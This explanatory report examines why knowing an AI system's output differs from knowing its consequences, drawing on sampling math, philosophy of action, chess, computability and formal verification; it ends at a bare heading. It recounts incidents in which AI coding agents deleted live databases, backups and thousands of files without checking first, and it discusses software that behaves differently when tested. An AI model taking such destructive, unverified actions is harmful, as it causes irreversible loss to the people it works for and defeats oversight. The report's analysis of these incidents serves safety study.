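# Knowing an AI system's outputs versus knowing what those outputs would do

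## How an AI system's output comes to affect the world

Anyone who can run an AI model can see what it produces for a given input. Finding out what would happen if somebody ran the code in that answer, or took its advice, is often much harder. People who work on AI safety care about the difference because they want to catch harmful answers before anyone acts on them, and because more and more AI systems act on their own answers without a person reading them first.

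In this report, an *output* is anything a model produces for a given input, such as text, code, a plan or a command to another program. A *consequence* is a change in the world that happens because someone or something acted on an output. The *environment* is everything outside the model that an output affects, including computers, physical objects, people and the institutions they work in.

### What a model computes

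A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its *weights* are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusted and that stay fixed while people use the model. Text goes in as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model then computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token:

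p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the "temperature", a setting that whoever runs the model can choose.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case of a customer-support system with only four possible next tokens. The scores are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a question and −1.0 for denying the request. At a temperature of 1, these become probabilities of about 64, 20, 14 and 2 per cent. Software around the model then either takes the most probable token or draws one at random. A random draw amounts to laying the four probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1 and choosing the token whose segment contains a random number. A draw of 0.5 selects "look up the order", while 0.7 selects "escalate". Raising the temperature to 2 lowers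 the probability of looking up the order to 45 per cent, and reducing the temperature to 0.5 raises it to 87 per cent.

The system adds the chosen token to the input and repeats the calculation until the output is complete. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10^94 twenty-token continuations, so nobody could list in advance everything a model might produce. But it is easy to find out what the model produces in a particular case by running it.

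An AI system can also, in principle, produce the same output twice. The "random" numbers come from a formula that starts from a value called the seed, and the same seed gives the same draws. Two people with the same weights, input, settings and seed therefore compute the same probabilities and draw the same token at every step. *EigenAI* (2026) tested this on two machines with the same type of chip, and all 10,000 runs matched exactly. The scores differed by about one part in ten million between two different types of chip, because the chips round their arithmetic differently.

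Small rounding differences can change a model's output. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines sent one model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with random sampling switched off, and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and further differences followed. The server handles requests in batches whose size depends on other users' traffic. Batch size changes the order in which the server adds numbers, which changes the rounding. When the researchers fixed the order of the arithmetic, all 1,000 answers were identical.

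A customer of a company-hosted model does not control the server. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) collected 320 programs from two hosted models and warns that nobody can regenerate them bit for bit. The researchers saved the programs, though, and everything they did with the saved copies repeats exactly. A saved copy is enough for most purposes, because it shows what the output was.

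### From output to consequence

An AI system's output has almost no effect on the world unless someone or something acts on it. In the most familiar case, a person reads the output and decides what to do. Someone who asks a chatbot how to treat a burn might follow the advice, follow half of it, or decide it sounds wrong and call a doctor. What happens to the burn depends on both the advice and what the person does with it.

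A computer that runs an output as code does not reconsider it first. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of two database queries, one selecting customers whose status is "active" and the other selecting those whose status is "active" or "pending". The queries are nearly identical as text, but if the program then bills everyone selected, the second query causes it to bill the pending customers too.

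The output can also be a command to a tool. The model produces a short structured line that names, say, a refund tool and an order number, and the surrounding software recognises the line and carries out the command. This has become routine in parts of the software business. AI agents create 60 per cent of the new databases at Supabase, a company that hosts databases for other people's applications, according to Knight (2026) in *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance*.

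Organisations also follow outputs as plans. A firm might adopt a model's proposal for reorganising its customer service, and then dozens of people carry it out over months, each filling in whatever the plan left vague. The effects arrive late and are mixed with those of everything else that happened in the meantime. Hydari and Iqbal treat such effects as a separate level, that of refund decisions and legal exposure, and point out that no random seed controls it. A firm has to observe and measure what happens.

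The same model can serve in a chatbot or in an agent. A chatbot produces a reply and stops, and a person decides what to do next. An *agent* is an AI system that acts repeatedly and receives the results of its earlier actions as new input. In Hydari and Iqbal's description, each round begins when the software assembles an input from the goal, the history so far and the list of available tools. The model produces an output, which the software reads as an action and carries out. The environment then returns a result, which goes into the input for the next round.

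An action's result depends on both the action and the state of the environment at that moment. Two runs with identical weights and seeds can therefore diverge as soon as a web page changes or a customer cancels an order. Small differences in output also matter more for an agent than in a chat. An unlikely token in a chat usually changes only the wording, but in an agent it can mean that a customer's case goes to a human instead of being looked up, and each later round then builds on that. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, add that an action can look safe when the agent takes it but change the environment in a way that leads to irreversible damage several rounds later.

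### Judging before and judging after

A person, a group or another AI system is usually responsible for deciding whether an output is acceptable. This *evaluator* can make the decision at either of two points.

An evaluator can first judge an output by examining it before anyone acts on it. This is called *inspection*, and a bad output caught at this stage does no harm. Hydari and Iqbal recommend that software check an agent's commands and their details before execution, especially when money, records or security are involved. The evaluator has to rely on the output and what it already knows about the environment. For code, it can sometimes learn more, for instance by running a program in an isolated copy of the system or by proving mathematically that the program meets its specification.

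The second moment comes afterwards, when the evaluator can look at what happened. The evaluator has far more information by then, but it may be too late to use it. PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses, had an AI coding agent with access to its systems. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* reports that the agent took nine seconds to delete the company's live database and the backups stored with it, using a single command to the hosting provider.

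TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* (2026) relays another developer's account, from a since-deleted Reddit post, of an agent that deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. Someone watching would have had little time to step in. The agent was rebuilding a test environment, a job that normally involves deleting old files. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, some of the folders in that environment were links to the developer's live files, and the agent followed them.

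When an AI system acts as an agent, the result of each action is available before the next begins. This helps a good deal when each step is small and reversible, but not when a single step destroys the backups.

Inspection is also harder when the output is better than what its evaluator could have produced. An output is *superhuman* when it does its job better than anything the best human experts could have come up with. The term refers to quality, not speed, and applies to one kind of task at a time. An early example is the program AlphaZero, which surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself, according to an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. There are now examples in mathematics too. In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed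 to prove for decades.

A competent checker can go through even a very strange proof line by line. In Go, by contrast, a child can see where a stone has been placed, but a professional may have no idea how that move will affect the game fifty moves later.

MIRI's essay generalizes from this second sort of case. It argues that the outputs of an artificial general intelligence pass through the real world, an enormous domain that people only partly know, before they have their effects, so people cannot tell by inspection whether those effects will be good. This is a strong conclusion about systems well beyond human ability, but the premise about the environment already holds for routine office work.

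### A command that an engineer has read in full

Web applications keep their data in tables, and developers change the layout of those tables by writing a file of commands called a *migration*. Prisma is a software tool that helps them do this. Suppose an AI system gives an engineer a one-line Prisma command to run. The command begins with `prisma migrate diff`, names the folder that holds the project's past migrations and the file that describes the layout the developers want, and ends with the option `--shadow-database-url`, followed by the address of a database.

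The engineer has read every character. Programmers usually use "diff" to mean a comparison, which does not normally change anything, but the engineer still hesitates because of the address.

Prisma's documentation page *About the shadow database* explains why that is sensible. To work out what the past migrations add up to, the tool replays them in a second, disposable database, called the shadow database. If a developer has supplied one by hand, the tool resets it before starting. The page warns that giving the real database's address as the shadow database's address might delete everything in the real database. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post on Prisma's blog, adds that the tool doesn't ask for confirmation before the wipe.

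On 28 July 2026, a Claude Opus 5 coding agent with full access to a developer's personal project ran a Prisma comparison using the live database's address as the shadow database's. Prisma dropped all 22 tables, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), which relies on the developer's own report. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, an article on a Russian security news site, adds that Prisma rebuilt the tables from an out-of-date migrations folder, so it did not recreate two tables missing from that folder. A few minutes later, the agent reported that it had destroyed the database and was at fault. The developer eventually recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

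People make the same mistake without AI. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, a post on the hosting company Railway's support forum, a user describes running the command by hand with the live database's address and being left with no tables and no automatic backups.

Madden, whose company was promoting a new version without shadow databases, blames the design of the old tool. Antipov puts more weight on the unrestricted access that the developer had granted. Both explanations are about the environment, and an evaluator could not have learned either fact from the command alone. The same command with a different address at the end is a harmless comparison. To find out whether the command is harmless, the engineer has to check what database is at that address, what it holds and whether anyone has a copy.

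## What it takes to know an output and what it takes to know its consequences

The engineer in the Prisma example could see the whole command but was missing a fact about a database. Some notation helps show which facts an evaluator might be missing and where those facts could come from.

### Two formulas

Write f for the model with its weights and settings fixed, x for the input and r for the random seed. The output is

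y = f(x, r)

Anyone who has f, x and r, or simply a saved copy of y, can find out what the output is.

For the consequence, let s be the state of the environment when someone acts on the output, and let o be what happens as a result. Then

o ~ P(o | s, do(y))

The result o comes from a probability distribution that depends on the state s and on somebody carrying out y. P is the environment's rule for turning a state and an action into a result. It can be as simple as an operating system's procedure for deleting a file or as complicated as how a city's drivers respond to a new toll.

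The notation do(y), from the statistical study of cause and effect, means that someone steps in and carries out y, as opposed to noticing that y has happened. The difference matters when people learn about consequences from past records. Suppose a firm's engineers have run a deletion command a thousand times without losing anything. If they always checked the backups first, those runs don't show what happens when an AI system runs the command without checking.

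*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system's environment with diagrams from the same branch of statistics, in which arrows run from causes to effects. A variable is *observable* for a decision-maker who has immediate access to it when deciding, and *latent* otherwise. By this definition, most of s is latent for most evaluators.

The last quantity is V(o), a number for how good or bad the result is. An evaluator who is unsure about s has to average over the possible states, so the expected worth of acting on y is

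E[V | do(y)] = Σ_s p(s) Σ_o P(o | s, do(y)) V(o)

where p(s) is the probability that the evaluator gives to state s. An evaluator can know y to the last character and still be missing s, P or V.

The engineer did not know s. The documentation explained what Prisma does to a shadow database, and losing a live database is clearly bad.

MIRI's essay gives an example of missing P. People in the thirteenth century who were shown a correct design for an air conditioner wouldn't understand why the air comes out cold, even if they examined every part and stood in the room where the machine was going to run. They would be missing some physics, chiefly that a gas cools when it expands. MIRI worries that a very capable AI system could base a plan on regularities that people haven't discovered. The same gap is common in medicine, where a chemist can know every atom of a new molecule and a doctor can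 know the patient well, yet neither may know what the molecule will do in that patient.

V can be missing even when the forecast is perfect. For example, an AI system might propose a new hospital schedule that everyone agrees will shorten the average wait for surgery by two weeks and add an hour's drive for patients in outlying villages. The hospital's board may still not know whether the schedule is an improvement, because nobody has settled how to weigh the shorter wait against the longer drive.

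### A script that clears a folder

Suppose an AI system writes a one-line script that deletes everything in a certain folder. At this firm, 97 per cent of such folders hold a cache, meaning temporary copies that the software can rebuild, and 3 per cent hold the only copy of some records. Clearing a cache frees disk space worth £10, and losing the records costs £10,000. The expected worth of running the script is

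0.97 × £10 − 0.03 × £10,000 = −£290.30

So it is a bad bet, although it would do no harm 97 times out of 100.

The evaluator might read the script again, more carefully. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what that can achieve:

P(records | y) = 0.03 × P(y | records) / [0.03 × P(y | records) + 0.97 × P(y | cache)]

If the system would have written the same line whatever the folder held, then P(y | records) and P(y | cache) are equal and cancel out. The answer is again 3 per cent, and rereading the line doesn't change it.

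Looking at the disk helps because an evaluator who opens the folder can run the script if it holds only cached images and stop if it holds invoices. Somebody who always looks first gains £10 in 97 cases out of 100 and loses nothing in the other three, which averages £9.70. Refusing to run the script at all earns nothing, so looking is worth up to £9.70, or a few minutes of an engineer's time. One look may not be enough, though, because finding invoices in the folder doesn't show whether they are the only copy. To learn that, the evaluator has to check the backups too.

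The script's text could carry information about the disk if the system listed the folder's contents before writing it. Suppose the system does this and, when it sees records, writes the script only one time in ten. The script's existence is then evidence that the folder holds no records, and the formula puts the probability that it does hold them at about 0.3 per cent. This information still comes from inspecting the disk, but here the system did the inspecting. The evaluator can use it only by knowing that the system looked and how it behaves when it finds records. A comment in the script that reads "cache only, safe to delete" is only as reliable as the check behind it.

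There seems to have been no such check before the PocketOS deletion. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* relays the agent's later account that it had guessed instead of verifying, and had not understood how the hosting company's storage volumes behaved across environments. An agent's explanation of its own conduct is weak evidence. But Jer Crane of PocketOS pointed out, independently of that account, that the backups were on the same volume as the live data and that the hosting company's system didn't require confirmation before wiping it. The location of the backups was part of s, and nobody could have found it in the text of the command. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

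Sometimes a reviewer already knows the fact needed to predict an output's consequences. David Loker of the code-review company CodeRabbit told Fortune (2026) about AI-written code that looked valid but rested on wrong assumptions about the company's system. It might have passed a quick review, and it would have taken down the live database. The fault was a mismatch between the code and the system, so a reviewer who knew only the code could not have found it.

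### One act under several descriptions

Philosophers faced the same problem in the 1950s, when they were trying to work out what makes a human action intentional. In a passage reprinted in the University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe’s Intention*, Elizabeth Anscombe considers a man sawing a plank that belongs to Smith. The man may know that he is sawing a plank but not that he is sawing Smith's plank, even though both descriptions are true of the same action.

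Anscombe's best-known example is a man pumping drinking water into the tank that supplies a house. Someone has contaminated the source with a slow poison whose effects nobody notices until it is too late for a cure. The leaders of a murderous regime live in the house. As the man pumps, his arm goes up and down, certain muscles contract, the pump clicks out a rhythm, and his shadow on a rockery looks like a face. Anscombe asks what he is doing. He is moving his arm, pumping water, filling the tank and poisoning the household, all with the same movement.

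In Anscombe's story, the man knows about the poison because the poisoner has told him. If nobody had told him, his arm would move exactly as before and the tank would fill just as fast. However long he studied his arm and the pump, he would have to test the water to discover that he was poisoning anyone.

He knows that he is pumping water from this source into that house. To conclude that he is poisoning the people in the house, he also needs to know that the water in the source is poisonous, which he can't learn from his arm or the pump. Similarly, someone who knows that the script deletes what is in the folder can't conclude that it destroys the firm's only tax records without also knowing that the folder holds them.

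In logic, two names for the same thing are interchangeable in a statement about what someone did, but not in a statement about what someone knew or intended. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of Oedipus, who with a single blow struck a man intentionally and struck his father unintentionally. Since the man was his father, it follows that Oedipus struck his father, but not that he knew it.

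In *Intention*, Anscombe also asks when the man at the pump poisons the household, since he may have gone home weeks before anyone falls ill. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Donald Davidson took an action to be something its agent does intentionally under some description. He answered the question about timing with the example of a queen who kills a king by pouring poison into his ear. Once she has moved her hand, she has nothing left to do. Her killing the king is the same event as her moving her hand, but the word "killing" describes that event by something it later caused. If Davidson is right, nobody could have found the king's death by examining the movement of the queen's hand, because the death was not part of that movement.

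Some philosophers disagree with Davidson and say that the movement and the killing are separate actions, one of which generates the other. On either theory, an onlooker who sees the movement but doesn't know about the killing is ignorant of the same thing. Davidson would say that the onlooker knows the action under one description but not another, and his critics would say that the onlooker knows about one action but not the other.

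The argument also holds if an AI system has no intentions, because it requires only that a command can have several true descriptions, some of which refer to things outside the command.

### Saying something and having an effect

When an output is meant for a person to read, its effect also depends on the reader. In his lectures *How To Do Things with Words*, the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin separates three things a speaker can do with one sentence. The *locutionary* act is saying certain words with a certain meaning. The *illocutionary* act is what the speaker does in saying them, such as warning, ordering or promising. The *perlocutionary* act is what the speaker brings about by saying them, such as persuading or frightening someone. If a man says "You can't do that", his illocutionary act is protesting, and his perlocutionary act may be stopping the other person or merely annoying them.

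Austin offers a rough test for distinguishing a protest or a warning from its effects. A speaker can warn or argue by saying "I warn you that" or "I argue that", but can't convince anyone by saying "I convince you that", because whether the listener is convinced isn't up to the speaker. We can therefore determine whether someone was arguing without knowing whether anyone was convinced. Austin adds that a speaker may aim at an effect that never occurs, or cause one that nobody intended.

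Suppose a chatbot replies that a rash is probably harmless but that the user should see a doctor if a fever develops. A careful reader can tell what the reply means and that it is advice, and a medical expert can judge whether the advice is good. But neither of them can tell from the reply whether the user will buy a thermometer or stop reading at "probably harmless".

The middle level depends partly on the surroundings. In Austin's example, the meaning of "It is going to charge" can be plain even when it is unclear whether the speaker is giving a warning. Likewise, kicking a ball counts as kicking a goal only because football has rules. A line of text that names a deletion tool and an order number might be an illustration in a chatbot's tutorial, but in an agent the surrounding software treats the same text as a command. So an evaluator has to know something about the environment even to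 tell what sort of act an output is, though this is usually easy to find out because somebody wrote the software.

Deciding where the consequences end is harder. Austin notes that if someone asks what a man did, we can answer that he moved his finger, pulled the trigger, fired a gun or shot the donkey, and all four answers may be correct. There is no rule about where to stop. The script deletes some files, which destroys some invoices, which leaves the firm unable to answer a tax inspector, who fines it. An evaluator has to decide how much of this chain o should include. The more it includes, the more facts about the world bear on it.

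### Chess, where nobody lacks a fact

In every example so far the evaluator has lacked some knowledge of the world, which might suggest that this is always what makes consequences hard to judge. Chess is a counterexample. Both players can see the whole position, the rules take up a few pages, and everyone agrees that a win is better than a draw. If the question is what result a move leads to when both sides play perfectly from then on, then the players have s, P and V. (How a particular opponent will actually reply is another matter. That is a fact about the opponent, and it isn't on the board.)

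The question has an answer, but nobody knows what it is. *Information and Search in Computer Chess* (2011) gives the mathematician Ernst Zermelo's result that either White can force a win, Black can, or each side can force at least a draw.

In principle, a player could find the best move in chess by listing every legal move, every reply to each of them, and so on until every game has ended, then working backwards on the assumption that each player always picks the move that is best for them. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, estimated how long this would take, and Hsu (2025), in *Shannon’s 1950 chess paper*, sets out the steps. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities. A typical game lasts about 40 such pairs of moves, which makes 1,000^40, or 10^120, lines of play. Shannon estimated that a machine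 examining a million of these a second would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move, though the division gives about 10^106. Hsu estimates that modern hardware might be 10^8 times faster, which makes no practical difference.

Many lines of play lead to the same positions, so a cleverer method would need less work, but there are still about 5 × 10^44 legal positions.

People have completed the calculation for chess positions with only a few pieces left. An *endgame tablebase* is a database that gives the result of perfect play for every position of a given kind, which a computer works out backwards from checkmate. *Op1*, an announcement from the free chess site Lichess, describes a new tablebase for eight-piece positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn block each other's path. It covers about 5 × 10^14 positions and takes up 63 tebibytes, but it contains only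 1.3 per cent of all legal eight-piece positions, and Lichess doesn't expect a full set any time soon.

In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov, Black had exactly one move on move 66 that would hold the draw, a bishop retreat to the corner of the board. It took about thirty years for anyone to establish this convincingly. The rules and the position of every piece were known from the start, but the analysis required better methods and more computing.

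Some chess moves win even though no spectator could tell that they do. *Tablebase revelations* (2026) mentions an eight-piece position in which one side wins in 584 moves, if the players ignore the rule that allows a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Someone who watched the first of those moves would have every relevant fact but wouldn't know that the move was winning.

Enough computing can remove this kind of ignorance completely. *Othello is Solved* (2023) shows that Othello, a simpler board game than chess, ends in a draw when both sides play perfectly. The work began with nearly three million positions that had 50 empty squares, of which 2,587 were enough for the proof. To settle those, the program solved about 1.5 billion later positions and searched about 1.5 × 10^18 positions, without any new information about the world.

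We can't rely on faster computers to do the same for every game. *Playing Games with Algorithms* describes a 1981 theorem by Fraenkel and Lichtenstein about chess on an n-by-n board, with more pieces as the board grows. They proved that deciding who wins from a given position is "EXPTIME-complete", which implies that the time needed in the worst cases grows faster than any fixed power of n. Because the theorem concerns ever larger boards, it doesn't rule out solving ordinary chess. For some questions about computer programs, such as whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, no general method works, however long it runs.

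### Missing facts and missing computation

An evaluator can therefore lack facts, computing power or both, and the remedies are different. If the evaluator doesn't know what is in the folder, more computing power won't help. Working out who is winning the chess game takes computing power, even when the evaluator can see the whole board.

MIRI's essay lists the shortages of computing power and of facts as separate reasons for concern. It says that an AI system smarter than people will consider options they don't, and that they can't trace all the consequences of its outputs in their heads. It also says that people have only partial knowledge of the real world. The difference matters for deciding which systems to worry about. The shortage of computing power gets worse as systems improve, because a stronger system finds moves whose merits take longer to see. The shortage of facts can cause a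 disaster with a fairly weak system, or with no AI at all, as it did when the user typed the Prisma command by hand.

Calculation and observation can also each partly make up for a shortage of the other. Friedl and colleagues recall the discovery of Neptune, which is too faint to see with the naked eye. Astronomers inferred the planet's existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In September 1846, Johann Galle found it with a telescope, about one degree from the calculated position. His observation then corrected the calculation.

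Another of their examples falls in between. A drone carries a camera and a LiDAR sensor, which measures distances with laser light, and a human operator receives all the data from both. But the operator can't interpret the LiDAR data, which is a cloud of points, so the drone may have a much better idea of the size and distance of the objects around it. Giving the operator more data of the same kind wouldn't help.

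Friedl and colleagues note that an AI system might also know more than people because it has more computing power, but they set that possibility aside and assume that everyone makes the best use of the information they have. This keeps their mathematics manageable, but it excludes chess and many ordinary business decisions, where having the information isn't enough to predict the consequences. A firm considering an AI-written plan to reorganise its customer service doesn't know which employees will resign. Even if it did, it would struggle to work out how the resignations, the new software and the Christmas rush would interact.

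### Does an agent's dependence on the world erase the distinction?

The formula y = f(x, r) describes a single output. An agent produces many, and every input after the first contains results that the environment has sent back. If e₁ is the result of the agent's first command y₁, then its second command is

y₂ = f((x, y₁, e₁), r₂)

Nobody can calculate y₂ without e₁, and e₁ is a consequence. So predicting an agent's outputs seems to require knowledge of the world too. If so, the line between outputs and consequences is in the wrong place.

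The premise is correct, and it limits what an evaluator can know when an agent starts work. Suppose an agent takes ten steps and the environment can respond to each in three ways, giving 3^10, or 59,049, possible sequences of events. Someone with the weights and the seeds could in principle work through them all by computing the agent's command in each of the 29,524 different situations it could face. At ten seconds per command, this would take about three and a half days. But real environments have more than three possible responses, and with a thousand at each step there would be 10^30 sequences.

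Even a complete list of an agent's outputs would describe only what the agent would do if the environment gave certain replies. Friedl and colleagues call this the agent's *policy*, a rule that assigns a decision to whatever information the agent receives. The policy determines how probable each course of events is only when combined with a model of the environment.

So the distinction still holds for an agent, but it applies at each step, between a command and the reply to it. Knowing what the agent would do after a given reply can be very useful. Suppose the agent lists the folder's contents before clearing it. The evaluator can make up two listings, one of cached images and one of invoices, give each to the model and see what it does next. If it deletes the images but asks for permission when it sees invoices, the 3 per cent chance that the folder holds records no longer matters much.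 If it deletes the files in both cases, the danger is unchanged. This test doesn't touch the real disk, but it covers only the two listings the evaluator thought of. A real folder might hold a mixture, or files with misleading names.

The saved log of a finished run records every reply the agent received, so anyone with the weights and seeds can recalculate every command it gave. But the log won't show whether the deleted files were the only copies unless the agent happened to check.

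### Is the world just a larger computation?

A more philosophical objection is that this difference, though real, is not fundamental. If the laws of physics are computable, the world is in effect a very large program. One could then write o = F(s, y), where F stands for those laws, and finding the consequence of an output would be the same kind of task as finding the output, except that it would take longer.

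Even if this is true, the two calculations require very different information. (If physics involves genuine chance, F gives the probabilities of results instead of a single result, which doesn't affect the argument.) To compute y, someone needs the weights, the input and the seed, which all exist as files that people can copy. To compute o, someone needs s, which for most outputs includes the contents of many computers and the memories and moods of everyone involved, and no file contains all of that. The man at the pump could know the laws of physics perfectly and still not know whether there was poison in the water. And anyone who had both F and s would still have to do the calculation, which people can't yet manage even for chess, with its 32 pieces and 64 squares.

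The objection holds for small, closed environments. If an engineer makes an exact copy of a server and runs the script there, the copy stands in for both F and s, and the engineer can see exactly which files disappear. For that question, knowing the output is nearly the same as knowing its consequence, apart from the work of making the copy. But the copy includes only the server, so it can't show consequences that involve people outside it, such as the tax inspector.

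F would not supply V either. A complete simulation of the coming year could show the hospital's board how long each patient would wait and how far each would drive, but the board would still have to decide which schedule it preferred.

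## Computer code and proofs: what can be checked before anything is acted on

People can work out the consequences of computer code in advance better than those of any other kind of output. A programming language has exact rules for what each instruction does to a computer's memory, so some of the consequences follow from the code alone. Anyone who has a sorting program and a list of customers can calculate the sorted list before using it for anything. But they can't work out from the program whether a letter will then reach each customer, because that depends on who has moved house.

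A theorem that Alan Turing published in 1936 implies that no evaluator can have a tool that correctly reports, for every program, whether it is safe to run.

### The limits of a universal checker

Turing's theorem concerns a simpler question, which is whether a program will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose somebody had written a perfect checker, H. It takes a program P and an input x, and always answers correctly, either "stops" or "runs for ever". A programmer could then build H into another program, D, which takes a program P as its input and works like this:

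1. D uses H to find out what P does when its input is P's own text.
2. If the answer is "stops", D goes into an endless loop.
3. If the answer is "runs for ever", D stops.

When D runs on its own text, it runs forever if H predicts that it will stop, and it stops if H predicts that it will run forever. H is wrong in both cases, so a perfect H can't exist.

The same limit applies to more practical questions, such as whether a program will ever delete a customer's file. For any program P and input x, an engineer could write a program Q that simulates P running on x, without access to real files, and then deletes a customer's file. Q deletes the file if and only if P stops on x. A program that could always predict file deletion could therefore also determine whether P stops on x, which no program can do for every P and x.

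In 1953, Henry Rice proved more generally that no procedure can correctly tell, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. "Behaviour" here means which results a program gives for which inputs. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to properties of the program's text, such as whether it contains the word "delete". It also doesn't apply to questions with a time limit, because anyone can find out whether a program stops within a million steps by running it for a million steps.

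It would be a mistake to conclude that nobody can establish anything about AI-written code. No procedure decides every program, but people can decide many individual programs, some of them easily. Here is one that adds up the numbers from 1 to 1,000:

    total = 0
    for i from 1 to 1000:
        total = total + i

The loop runs 1,000 times and stops. After pass i, the total is i(i+1)/2. This formula holds after the first pass, when the total is 1. If it holds after pass i, the next pass adds i+1, which gives (i+1)(i+2)/2, so it holds after that pass too. The program therefore ends with 500,500, and the same argument would work for a billion passes without anyone running them.

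Other short programs are much harder to predict. A few lines of code can try every combination of positive whole numbers a, b, c and n in turn, with n greater than 2, and stop if one satisfies aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. This program never stops, but proving that requires proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years.

However, an evaluator can use a checker that labels a program "safe" when it finds a proof and "unknown" when it doesn't. Rejecting every "unknown" program excludes some harmless ones, but Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a checker whose "safe" labels are always correct. If an AI system wrote the program, the evaluator can also ask for a version that is easier to check, such as one in which every loop has a fixed limit. Makers of antivirus software don't have that option, because they have to judge whatever code strangers have written.

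### What a test run shows

The simplest way to find out what a program does is to run it in a *sandbox*, an isolated copy of a computer environment where code can't affect the real one. A sandbox run shows exactly what the program did with one input, in one state of the copy. Agents can also use the results to correct their own code.

The effect of running code depends on the system's state as much as on the input. For instance, a trial of the Prisma command would have revealed the danger only if the sandbox included a copy of the live database with its tables.

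Software can also behave differently when it is being tested. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software in diesel cars that detected official emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

Evaluators usually run many tests, and a simple rule gives what they can conclude if none of them fails. Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of inputs, and a tester draws n inputs independently at random. The probability of seeing no failures is

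(1 − p)ⁿ

If a program has probability p of failing each independent test, its chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. This equals 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n tests without a failure, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. For 3,000 tests, the bound is 0.1 per cent. That may be too high for software that handles a million requests a day, which could still fail on almost 1,000 of them.

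The bound holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. For example, a function might take two 64-bit numbers (whole numbers from 0 to 2^64 − 1) and return their average, rounded down. The obvious method is to add them and halve the sum. But if the sum is too big for 64 bits, it wraps round past zero, like the mileage counter in an old car, and the average comes out wrong. About half of all pairs trigger this fault, so a tester who draws evenly from the whole range will find it almost immediately, while one who uses only numbers below a million will never find it, even with three billion tests. Experienced programmers make this mistake too. Joshua Bloch, who wrote the search function in Java's standard library, reported in 2006 that it had contained a version of the same fault for about nine years.

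Nobody can avoid the problem by testing every pair, because there are 2^128 of them, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A computer that tried a billion pairs a second would need about 10^22 years. A function could pass 3,000 tests drawn uniformly at random from the whole range and still fail on 10^35 pairs. Random testing would almost certainly miss a back door that opened for a single pair.

A tester also needs some way to recognise a failure. Crashes are easy to recognise, but the faulty average function returns a wrong number without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers faults like this, in which software breaks unstated rules about how it should work, and explains that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The researchers tried four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest worked best.

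### From a specification to a checked proof

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program meets a *specification*, an exact statement of what the program must do. For a corrected version of the average function, a single proof can cover all 2^128 pairs of input values.

The first step is to specify that, for every pair of 64-bit numbers a and b, the function returns (a + b)/2, rounded down. The corrected program swaps the numbers if a is larger than b. It then subtracts a from b, halves the difference, rounds down and adds the result to a.

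The proof has to show that no step wraps round and that the answer is right. Since a is no larger than b, the difference b − a lies between 0 and b, so it fits in 64 bits. Adding half that difference to a gives at most b, which also fits. The answer is right because a + (b − a)/2 equals (a + b)/2, and since a is a whole number, rounding (b − a)/2 before adding a gives the same result as rounding afterwards.

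People can check that proof by reading it, but proofs about real software can run to millions of lines. For those, people use a *proof assistant*, a program such as Lean or Rocq in which an author writes every step in a formal language. A small core of the program, the *kernel*, checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes proof writing an excellent job for language models. If a model writes nonsense, the kernel rejects it and the model has to try again. The evaluator doesn't need to trust the proof's author or understand how the author found the proof. People disagree about whether other kinds of output are also easier to check than to produce.

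The proof about averages describes an idealised machine. It applies to a real one only if the chip subtracts and halves as its manual describes, and if the compiler, which translates a programmer's code into instructions for the chip, does so faithfully. Relying on the proof also means assuming that the specification is what somebody wanted. If a shop uses the function to split a bill between two customers and charges each of them the result, it loses a penny on every odd total, even though the proof is correct. Kleppmann expects that writing the right specification will become the hard part as AI systems take over the proving.

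Until recently, proving code correct was hard for AI models. *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs Not Just Tests* compares two families of models, dating from January 2025 to April 2026, on the same 20 programming tasks. The models' success rate at writing code that passed the tests was 75 to 95 percentage points higher than their success rate at proving that a reference solution met its specification. Without a proof, the evaluator has only the tests to rely on, though failing to find a proof doesn't show that the code is wrong.

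### Proofs for 123 libraries

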